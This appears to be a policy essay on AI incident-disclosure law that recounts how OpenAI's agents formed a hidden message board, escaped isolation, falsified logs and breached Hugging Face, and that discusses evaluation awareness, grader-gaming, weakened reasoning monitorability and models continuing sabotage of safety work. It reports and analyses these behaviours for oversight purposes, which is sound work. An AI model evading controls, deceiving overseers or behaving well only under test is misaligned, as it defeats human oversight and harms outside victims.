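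A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If real work trailed the benchmarks by that much and kept the same four-month doubling time, dangerous abilities would arrive about 20 months later, but the response window would be no longer, because only slower growth lengthens it. Naam claims that growth is slower too, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose far less from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, legislatures have more time than the benchmarks suggest. But he has only four months of data from one company, and OpenAI's agents improved quickly on longer tasks that they still usually failed.

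METR has also found agents unimpressive when they work alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two improved training speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent, while people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent. Two older models made no real progress. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace the volunteers, but it doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, where AI mostly assists human researchers.

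The forecasts are correspondingly far apart. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's estimate that, on current trends, Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and AI research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to take decades to transform society.

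The extrapolations are weak evidence because they assume that about a year of faster progress will continue or speed up. But forecasters have also recently underestimated the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. A legislature would be taking a middle position if it planned for a four-month doubling time and treated a much shorter one as a serious possibility.

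It could also try to lengthen the window. In an essay on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. He asked Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. That wait could add two or three months to the window for every new generation of models, far more than a faster reporting deadline saves. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to its own 14 days. A mandatory wait would go beyond disclosure, but regulators would need disclosure to enforce it.

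### What would settle the question

Another year of index scores that include unreleased models would be the most informative evidence. If Anthropic's pace rises from twice the old rate to three or four times, while its spending and computing power grow no faster than before, a feedback loop is the likely explanation. A pace that stays at twice the old rate would suggest a one-time increase, and a return to the old rate would support the view that Anthropic was catching up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of forecasters, defined rapid acceleration as a more than threefold increase. The top of METR's present range already reaches threefold.

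If AI assistance caused Anthropic's pace to double, similar tools should eventually have a similar effect at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI reports a pace of 16.4 points a year, which is only about 17 percent faster than Epoch's figure for the best models overall, and the two figures cover different periods.

One way to test Naam's objection is to track the length of the tasks that agents can complete with 80 percent reliability in real research. If that length starts doubling every few months, he loses his main reason for expecting slower progress. If it stays at a few minutes while benchmark scores rise sharply, the benchmarks are a poor guide to how much time there is to respond.

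A company could measure how much its best agents speed up research by taking them away from some randomly chosen teams for a few months and comparing those teams' progress with that of the others. OpenAI has so far asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. These answers show how much researchers value the agents, which may differ from how much faster they work with them.

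The other unknown is k, the distance between the first noticeable level of an ability and the catastrophic one. Companies could estimate k for dangers that develop in stages, such as hacking, by recording when a model first passes an easy test and when a later model can carry out a serious attack. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced specifically requires companies to publish these dates or the pace of their internal progress. OpenAI wants the law to make AI companies track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. Those reports would at least show whether T is shrinking.

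## Whether dangers show themselves early, and whether a disclosure law brings them to light

The response window opens only when someone sees a sign of danger. A disclosure law can make use of that sign only if the danger causes visible trouble before it causes a catastrophe, the developer notices the trouble, and the law requires the developer to report it. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organizations, so there are now real events to check against all three conditions.

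### Which dangers cause trouble early

Misuse usually shows up early, because criminals and spies attack many targets and some attackers get caught. At a California Assembly hearing on August 10, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's model to spy on about 30 organizations. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic could see this because the group was using its service. The company shut the group out, told the victims and published an account.

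The victims of such an attack may know only that someone has broken in. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the same hearing that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came from a frontier model. Misuse therefore gives ample warning that attacks are getting worse, but less warning that AI is the reason. The warning can also come very late. Guru cited figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that the average time attackers took to start exploiting a newly discovered software flaw fell from about two months in 2018 to about five days in 2023.

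Accidents with autonomous agents are also likely to become visible, partly because developers run so many agents that even a rare failure will happen to some of them. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the hearing that investigators of the company's July incident had to go through billions of agent actions.

A scheming model that waits for its chance is hard to detect through incident reports. If it understands that a failed attempt would get it retrained or shut down, it will behave well until it expects to succeed, so there will be no incident to report beforehand.

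A year without a visible incident is therefore good evidence against some dangers and almost no evidence against others. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a company's models are safe, a 10 percent chance that they are dangerous and clumsy, and a 10 percent chance that they are dangerous and patient. Suppose also that clumsy models have a 10 percent chance of getting through a year without a visible incident, while safe models and patient models each have a 95 percent chance. After a year without one, the chance that the models are clumsy falls to about 1 percent, and the chance that they are patient rises slightly, to about 11 percent.

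The agents in OpenAI's July incident were not patient. They wrote out their reasoning in readable text, including doubts about whether their actions were allowed, and they overloaded one of the company's own services. But they also falsified parts of their activity logs, according to an independent report described by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. So models that are still bad at concealment have already tried it. This is the best reason to hope for some warning even about patient models, since a less capable predecessor may try the same thing and get caught. That hope depends on the developer doing more than training away each case it can see, because that may leave only the cases it can't see.

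### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July breach to May. The company was training several research models it did not plan to release, and it intended many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. On May 12 an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Notes like this grew into a message board, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May.

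On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using to pass messages. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Those leading the response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents had communicated. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

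By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the message board and were back online. Many were stuck on a very difficult hacking test and searched other companies' systems for the answers. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local's report on the independent investigation, about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16.

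OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where a security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19. The next day the company connected that activity to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI discovered its role: it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

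OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face hack on July 21 and gave more detail at a security conference on August 5. The full reports came out on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by the company and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

The danger was thus visible for about six weeks before the attack, and part of OpenAI had seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The case gives little support to the view that dangers will arrive without warning, but a good deal to the view that companies will overlook the warnings they get.

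### How long the incidents stayed hidden

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,000 of its own test logs, where it found three cases of its models entering the systems of real organizations. According to Guru, an outside company that ran the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, and the real organizations had names very similar to those of the exercise's targets. The earliest breach dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months.

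Two other cases came out in September. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that ties OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. The Australian government learned on September 10 that its Medicare portal had been accessed on June 18.

| Incident in 2026 | Began | Developer noticed | Outsiders learned | Delay from start to disclosure | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
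| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet | May 12 to 26 | Late May | August 5 to 26 | 10 to 15 weeks | OpenAI published it |
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19 | July 16 | 5 days | Hugging Face announced it, and OpenAI followed on July 21 |
| Anthropic's models enter three organizations | From April | Late July | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic published it |
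| Agents hijack a German website | May | – | Early September | 3 to 4 months | Reuters reported it |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | – | September 10 | 84 days | The Australian government received notice |

The public learned about the Hugging Face breach far sooner than about the others, and it is the only one in the table that a victim announced. Once the two developers understood that their models had broken into someone else's systems, they disclosed it quickly. OpenAI did so two days after its first alert, and Anthropic did so at most nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Most of the delay in those cases came before the developer noticed anything. The events of May are the exception, because some OpenAI staff knew about them at least two months before the public did.

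### Why the breach "did not meet the threshold"

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, whether his agency had received any reports under SB 53. Snow replied that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold." He had already told the committee that the companies' disclosures were voluntary.

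Snow did not say which of the law's criteria the breach had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan responded by listing the law's thresholds for computing power, spending, injuries and damage. But the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and an event that meets any one of them is reportable.

1. *Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.* The breach caused no known injury, so this clause does not apply, whatever the agents could reach on OpenAI's network.

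2. *Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.* SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both conduct and scale. The breach fits the conduct twice over, as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and as a model evading its developer's control. But the scale is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Nothing in the public accounts comes close to that.

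3. *Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.* OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for a while. Again, there was no injury.

4. *A frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.* The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk," and it must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior. No injury is necessary, so whether OpenAI had to report depends on this clause.

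Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the fourth clause in July and found each part uncertain. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available, because nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The falsified logs reported in August make deception much easier to argue.

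The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior," meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking within a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better. Some of the earlier activity also took place during training, when there was no evaluation.

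KQED describes another event that fits the exception better. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a closed system and send back a message. It did so, then went beyond the challenge by building a route to the wider internet. It is debatable whether the exception covers that extra step.

The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and that an intrusion with limited losses is far less severe than mass death. But OpenAI itself called the breach evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. After publishing that statement, OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the event demonstrated no material increase in risk. It could still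 argue this, however, because the law does not say what the increase should be measured against.

Snow was therefore right about three clauses and may have been wrong about the fourth. He spoke 16 days before the detailed reports came out, and they make the case for coverage look stronger. His agency has not changed its position. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

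Anthropic's breaches fit the definition even less well. The connection was already open, so its models did not break out of anything. Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

The injury requirement was added late in the bill's passage. A California Legislature bill analysis lists, among the final amendments, narrowing some kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm." *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide, notes that those amendments added the words "death or bodily injury." Without those words, the third clause would have covered any loss of control of a frontier model, and the July breach would almost certainly have been reportable.

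### What came out without the law

One interpretation of the events of 2026 is that SB 53 was not needed, because the public heard about the warnings anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their systems, and OpenAI's account is far more detailed than the short, confidential report the law would have required. Bauer-Kahan, who is critical of the law, said the voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than what the state would receive under it.

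The weakness of this reading is that much of the record depends on a single victim. Hugging Face is a technology company whose own security staff used AI agents to detect and reconstruct the attack, and it published within five days. OpenAI's alert three days later concerned its own network, so OpenAI would probably have found the breach anyway. It would then have had to tell Hugging Face something, but it would have had more choice about when and how much to tell the public. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had published. If the agents had broken into a small water utility instead, its staff might not have noticed, and several of the later disclosures might never have happened.

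If OpenAI's repairs in early July had worked, the agents would have lost their message board and internet access before they reached any other company. Everything from May 12 to July 7 would still have happened, including weeks of unauthorized communication and an outage. But there would have been no victim to disclose the incident, and no part of SB 53 would clearly have required a report. It would probably have remained an internal security ticket. The public would not have learned the most useful part of the warning, that agents had begun to cooperate against their restrictions, which in the actual case happened two months before they attacked anyone.

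Companies sometimes volunteer incidents of this kind. KQED reports that on July 20 OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its testing environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The number of similar incidents that have gone undisclosed is unknown. KQED also reported in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed nothing, and warned that their silence did not rule out incidents. By August 10, Snow listed Meta among the companies whose systems had broken into real businesses.

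Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide which questions get answered. METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's request. They examined activity from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune, or from June 26 to July 13, according to Mission Local. Both periods leave out late May, when OpenAI staff first saw the activity. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question. A regulator would most want an answer to that question, because it bears on whether the company would catch the next incident.

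### What a wider definition would have changed

Others argue instead that the law failed because its definition was too narrow. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on whether an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include surprising behavior, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields and security failures. Under their approach, deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Federal drafters have also moved toward a broader definition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers do not require harm.

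A wider definition would not have brought the breach itself to light any sooner. The reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, so a 72-hour rule would have required a report by July 23, and California's 15-day rule would have required one by August 4. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on July 21, before either deadline.

A disclosure law could have given warning before the attack on Hugging Face if it had required developers to report any case in which a model got around the barriers meant to isolate it. If OpenAI had recognized such a case by May 31, California's 15-day rule would have made the report due on June 15, which was 26 days before the attack. A 72-hour rule would have made it due on June 3, 38 days before the attack.

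The Office of Emergency Services could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, so much of the benefit would have had to come from inside the company. To decide whether an event was reportable, someone would have had to describe it to the lawyers and senior staff, who might then have recognized the same problem when the service crashed on July 4. This is speculative, but it addresses the failure OpenAI describes, in which the people who dealt with the outage were not those who had seen the message board.

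Which incidents a disclosure law covers depends on its exact wording. In August OpenAI proposed an amendment to SB 53, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the events of late May, when the agents were mostly getting around OpenAI's own controls.

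The amendment does address a problem that no definition can fix, which is that a duty to report discoveries does not oblige anyone to look for them. Even under the widest definition, Anthropic would have had nothing to report until July, because nobody had checked the logs for breaches. A duty to monitor would also remove the temptation to avoid finding problems, though it requires more than disclosure.

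Arnold and Llerena also say the present definition is circular. A developer has to determine whether an event involved deception and whether it showed increased risk before it knows whether to report it, but the answers often become clear only after an investigation. They suggest that developers file a simple notice early and a fuller report once they have dealt with the problem, and that officials have the power to ask for more information. With that power, officials in the OpenAI case could have asked about the weeks that the outside investigators agreed not to examine.

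A definition of a reportable incident can also be too broad. METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt were reportable, the state might leave a report of a serious one unread for as long as Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed in its logs. Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has to decide how to sort the incident information it receives.

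### What aviation does with near misses

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

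The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report things that nearly went wrong. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system, removes the names and publishes what it learns. The regulator generally won't penalize someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Reporting to this system is voluntary, but airlines must separately report a short list of serious events at once, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt.

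A two-level reporting system could avoid both a narrow definition of reportable events and a flood of reports. The law could require developers to report a few events even if nobody is hurt, including the theft of model weights, a model's escape from isolation and any unauthorized entry into an outside system. Developers could report less serious anomalies to a confidential system, without punishment for anyone involved.

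Aviation also shows how much depends on sharing warnings. Anthropic found its breaches because it read about OpenAI's. If Anthropic had found the first one in April and told other developers, OpenAI might have checked the isolation of its own tests more carefully before July, though the causes differed enough that this might not have prevented the attack. SB 53 would do little to spread such a warning, because its incident reports are confidential. Even if the law had covered everything in the table, other developers might have waited months to read about it in the state's yearly summary.

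The comparison with aviation has limits. A crew that nearly hits a mountain usually knows it and has good reason to want the problem fixed, whereas an AI company may never read the logs that record a near miss and would be embarrassed to find one. A model that misbehaves only when it is likely to succeed may also produce no near misses.

Aviation's practice of taking reports from individuals may be its most useful feature to copy. Someone at OpenAI saw the agents' messages in late May. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but an engineer who saw one program leave a note for another would be unlikely to think of it as a catastrophic risk. A pilot would only have to believe that something had gone wrong and that others might want to know.

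## Whether test results can be believed when models may know they are being tested

A company about to release a new model has few or no incidents to report, so most of what it discloses comes from tests. A test is useful only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in real use, which has become doubtful because many models can now recognize a test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with its model Claude Mythos 5, describes a test of how the model handles a dangerous prescription. The company gave the model to selected partners in June. During the test, Mythos 5 found a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose, about to go out with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered which behavior the testers would count as correct. It concluded that it should raise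 the alarm but not act on the prescription itself. That may well be the right decision, but the test showed what the model does when it thinks it is being graded, which may not be what it would do if it thought a patient was in danger.

### Honest reports that mislead

Suppose two companies test whether their models will help someone make a biological weapon. The first company's model helps in 12 of 100 attempts, but the company reports that it found no significant risk. Its records contradict its report, so an employee can expose the false claim, an auditor can catch it and the state can fine the company.

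The second company's model refuses all 100 times, and the company reports this accurately. But the model refuses because it recognizes the test, and it would comply with the same request from a real customer. The company's records match its report, and no employee knows of anything worse. Fines and whistleblower protection don't help here, because nobody at the company has lied or hidden anything.

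In an intermediate case, a company knows that its model recognizes its tests and publishes the results without saying so. The numbers are true, but the company has reason to think readers will trust them too much. A law can address this omission fairly easily by requiring developers to report what they know about evaluation awareness.

### How much a clean report is worth

If 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous and the tests catch 90 percent of them, ten dangerous models pass. If the tests also raise a false alarm for 5 percent of the 900 safe models, 855 safe models pass. A model that passes then has a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.2 percent, down from 10 percent before the test.

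If the tests catch only 30 percent of the dangerous models, 70 of the 100 pass. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is then 70 in 925, or about 7.6 percent, so readers learn very little from a clean report.

| Share of dangerous models that the tests catch | Chance of danger after a clean report | Chance of danger after a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
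| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

Bad results are much more informative than clean ones. Even with the tests that miss 70 percent of dangerous models, a bad report raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 40 percent. A bad result also usually comes with a record of what the model did, which other people can check. If checking cuts the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, a bad report raises that chance to 77 percent, while a clean report is hardly more informative than before.

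Evaluation awareness can make otherwise good tests unreliable. Suppose the tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models that don't realize they are being tested. If dangerous models recognize the tests two thirds of the time, and behave well whenever they do, the tests catch only 30 percent of them.

Running more tests may not help. If ten tests each caught 30 percent of dangerous models and their misses were independent, fewer than 1 percent of the models that passed all ten would be dangerous. But if a dangerous model passes because it recognizes every test, ten passes are little better evidence of safety than one.

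A model that recognizes a test may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it has concluded that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In one biology test, a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests justified helping partly by saying that it was in an evaluation. Bad results can therefore be false alarms, and a company with an embarrassing result has an incentive to explain it this way.

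### How well models recognize tests

The most careful public measurement is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, such as whether it looked like part of a benchmark.

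Each model's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but that compares its small Haiku model with its large Opus model, so size may explain part of the gain.

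These scores show what models can do when asked directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. But this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The choice of questions alone could change a model's score by up to 0.08, and scores also varied with which model had written the real-use transcripts.

The UK institute used a harder comparison on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the institute reports giving it pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation. Opus 5 picked out the real one 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.7, which is about three months older. Yet Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8 percent of the institute's unprompted runs. A developer that counted only these remarks could conclude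 that its model rarely recognizes tests, even though it can nearly always do so if asked.

How often models say they suspect a test is an erratic measure in other ways. Anthropic found that the rate was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models but lower in Opus 5, and it doesn't know why. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research saw signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

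Training may cause part of the problem, since it consists largely of scored tasks. Anthropic found that internal signs of thinking about a grader increased as it trained Mythos 5, mainly in coding tasks where the model could gain by exploiting the grader. If that is typical, companies may be unintentionally making their tests less reliable.

### Whether recognizing a test changes what a model does

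A model can recognize a test and still behave as it would outside one. To find out whether Mythos 5 did, Anthropic tried to weaken the model's awareness of being tested. The company found patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany the idea of a test, suppressed them slightly, and reran 200 test scenarios in which the model had often mentioned testing.

When Anthropic suppressed one of the three patterns, Mythos 5 mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. For example, it more often accepted claims of permission that it could not verify and skipped steps that needed human approval. The model often noted a concern in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. Suppressing the other two patterns had weaker and less consistent effects.

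Anthropic describes the increases as modest, and help with weapons stayed rare throughout. This is evidence against the worst case, in which a model is harmless in tests and dangerous everywhere else. But the suppression was slight, and it may have changed more than the model's awareness of being tested. Suppressing unrelated patterns, such as one for a train arriving at a station, also changed the misbehavior scores, though by no more than the clearest of the three.

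The UK institute's results show how hard it is to interpret an improvement. The institute gave models the record of a research session in which they had already begun to undermine AI safety work, to see whether they would continue. Mythos 5 actively continued 13.6 percent of the time, while Opus 5 did so in only two of 1,482 runs. The Mythos 5 result is useful evidence of a problem. Anthropic may have fixed that problem in Opus 5, but the rate could also be lower partly because Opus 5 is better at recognizing tests. The institute writes that it "cannot be confident" that good performance reflects behavior in real use.

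More realistic tests would help. Anthropic found the least awareness of being tested in scenarios it had built from its own staff's real sessions. But some dangers are hard to stage convincingly. One scenario makes the model a purchasing assistant and asks it to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, which would look suspicious however well the testers wrote it. Anthropic suggests that a real request like this might also look like a test, in which case the model would behave the same way in both cases. Anthropic can't check this because it has no comparable records from real use.

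### How far a model's written reasoning can be relied on

Testers often read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before answering. If the model writes that it must be in a test, they can discount the result. Chains of thought can also help explain incidents. According to an expert cited by Fortune (2026), reading this text was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

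OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September and reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehavior from the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that models like Astra could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which the company told the model to try. The company also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Astra may therefore be better behaved, but outsiders are less likely to notice if it isn't.

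Evidence on how easily Anthropic's recent models can be monitored is mixed. The UK institute tested how much control models have over their reasoning by asking them to follow simple rules about its content. Mythos 5 succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview. A model that can do this on request may not do it unasked. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote down the key steps of math and physics solutions about as often as earlier models. The company agrees with the institute that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but thinks it is no worse than Mythos Preview.

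Anthropic also disclosed that technical errors had exposed the reasoning of Mythos 5 to its training process in a small fraction of cases. This matters because a model that is rewarded when its reasoning looks good may learn to make it look good. Nobody outside the company could have discovered the errors, and Anthropic could easily have kept quiet about them.

### What can restore some of the information

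The simplest remedy is to look at real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safeguards or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses, always to finish the user's task. That rate could still mean almost 1,000 attempts in ten million responses. The company also argues that its released models have generally behaved as its tests predicted. This is good evidence about ordinary work but much weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, which may not have come up yet.

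Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can sometimes reveal what the model's written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic uses a tool that translates internal activity into short phrases. While auditing expenses in one task, an early version of Opus 5 noticed that two rules covered the same receipt. It wrote that it would count both and mention the overlap. As it wrote this, the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care," although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer counted the receipt twice and did not mention the overlap.

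The tool's detection is impressive, but its output sometimes includes fabricated details. Anthropic compared three ways of measuring evaluation awareness, including this tool, and found that they agreed only weakly. The three may measure different kinds of awareness, or some may be inaccurate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, supports the first explanation and warns that safety claims can mislead unless the developer specifies which kind of awareness it measured.

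Outside evaluators help because they build different tests and have less to gain from a good result. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Forkast reports that the UK institute found that Astra carried out attacks on software supply chains in simulated environments. The model wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into code repositories.

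The two tests put Astra in different situations, so both results can be correct. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's 0 percent result would not have learned of the simulated attacks.

The last remedy is for companies to disclose how they tested. Li and colleagues want developers to publish awareness scores beside their safety results, so that readers can discount a test the model easily recognizes. Charnock and colleagues would add scores for how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. A single awareness rate may not be enough, because a model's behavior also depends on what kind of test it thinks it is in. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report both how often models suspect a test and how they interpret it.

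Publishing tests can help models recognize them. In the biology test mentioned earlier, the model recognized the format of the task from published studies. A sensible rule would require developers to publish scores and general methods but share the exact test questions confidentially with a regulator.

A disclosure-only law can require part of each remedy:

| Source of information | What a disclosure-only law can require | What needs a stronger law |
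|---|---|---|
| Real use | Reports of incidents and of any misbehavior rates the company has measured | A duty to monitor |
| Interpretability | Publication of relevant findings the company already has | A duty to do the analysis, or to let outsiders do it |
| Outside evaluators | A statement of who tested the model, with their conclusions unedited | A duty to give evaluators access |
| Test methods | Awareness scores, or an admission that the company has none, and any known training errors | A duty to run better tests |

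The requirement to publish evaluators' conclusions unedited would be easy to meet and useful. Anthropic already does this with the UK institute's findings, including the warning about whether good results can be trusted. Requiring companies to disclose when they have no awareness score would also put some pressure on them to measure awareness, without the state telling them how.

Companies could meet all these requirements and still publish falsely reassuring results. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation, and a law can't require companies to disclose knowledge that nobody has. But readers could at least tell a result that deserves some trust from one that deserves almost none.

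### What would show that tests are reliable

Nobody knows what share of dangerous models the tests catch, which is the most important number in the arithmetic. A company could estimate it with a blind trial. One team would train 30 models to have a hidden dangerous tendency and mix them with 30 ordinary ones. A second team would test all 60 without knowing which were which. If the second team caught 27 of the 30 dangerous models, the true rate would probably lie between 73 and 98 percent; if it caught nine, between 15 and 49 percent. A trial of this size could therefore distinguish the useful tests in the example from the nearly useless ones. The main weakness is that a tendency planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

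Before releasing a model, developers could also publish a forecast of how often each kind of misbehavior will occur in real use, then publish the actual rates six months later. Anthropic's claim that its models behave as expected would be much stronger if outsiders could compare the two. Several accurate forecasts in a row, from several companies, would be good evidence that tests predict ordinary behavior, though they would show less about rare catastrophes.

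A score of about 50 percent on the UK institute's paired comparison would also be encouraging, since that is what a model that can't tell tests from real use would get. Anthropic's models have been moving away from that figure. Another encouraging result would be if several different ways of suppressing evaluation awareness all succeeded and the model's behavior didn't change.

The clearest evidence against the tests would be a model seriously misbehaving in real use in a way that its company's tests had found happened 0 percent of the time. For example, if Astra broke into an outside system while working on a difficult task for a customer, OpenAI's 0 percent result would lose most of its value, and so would similar results from other companies that test the same way.

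## Whether the rules can be strengthened in time, and what preemption changes

Under a disclosure-only law, a warning helps mainly if the company restrains itself or legislators pass a stronger law. In 2026 companies paused work within days or weeks of an incident, but legislatures usually need a year or more to bring a new law into force.

### How fast each side has moved

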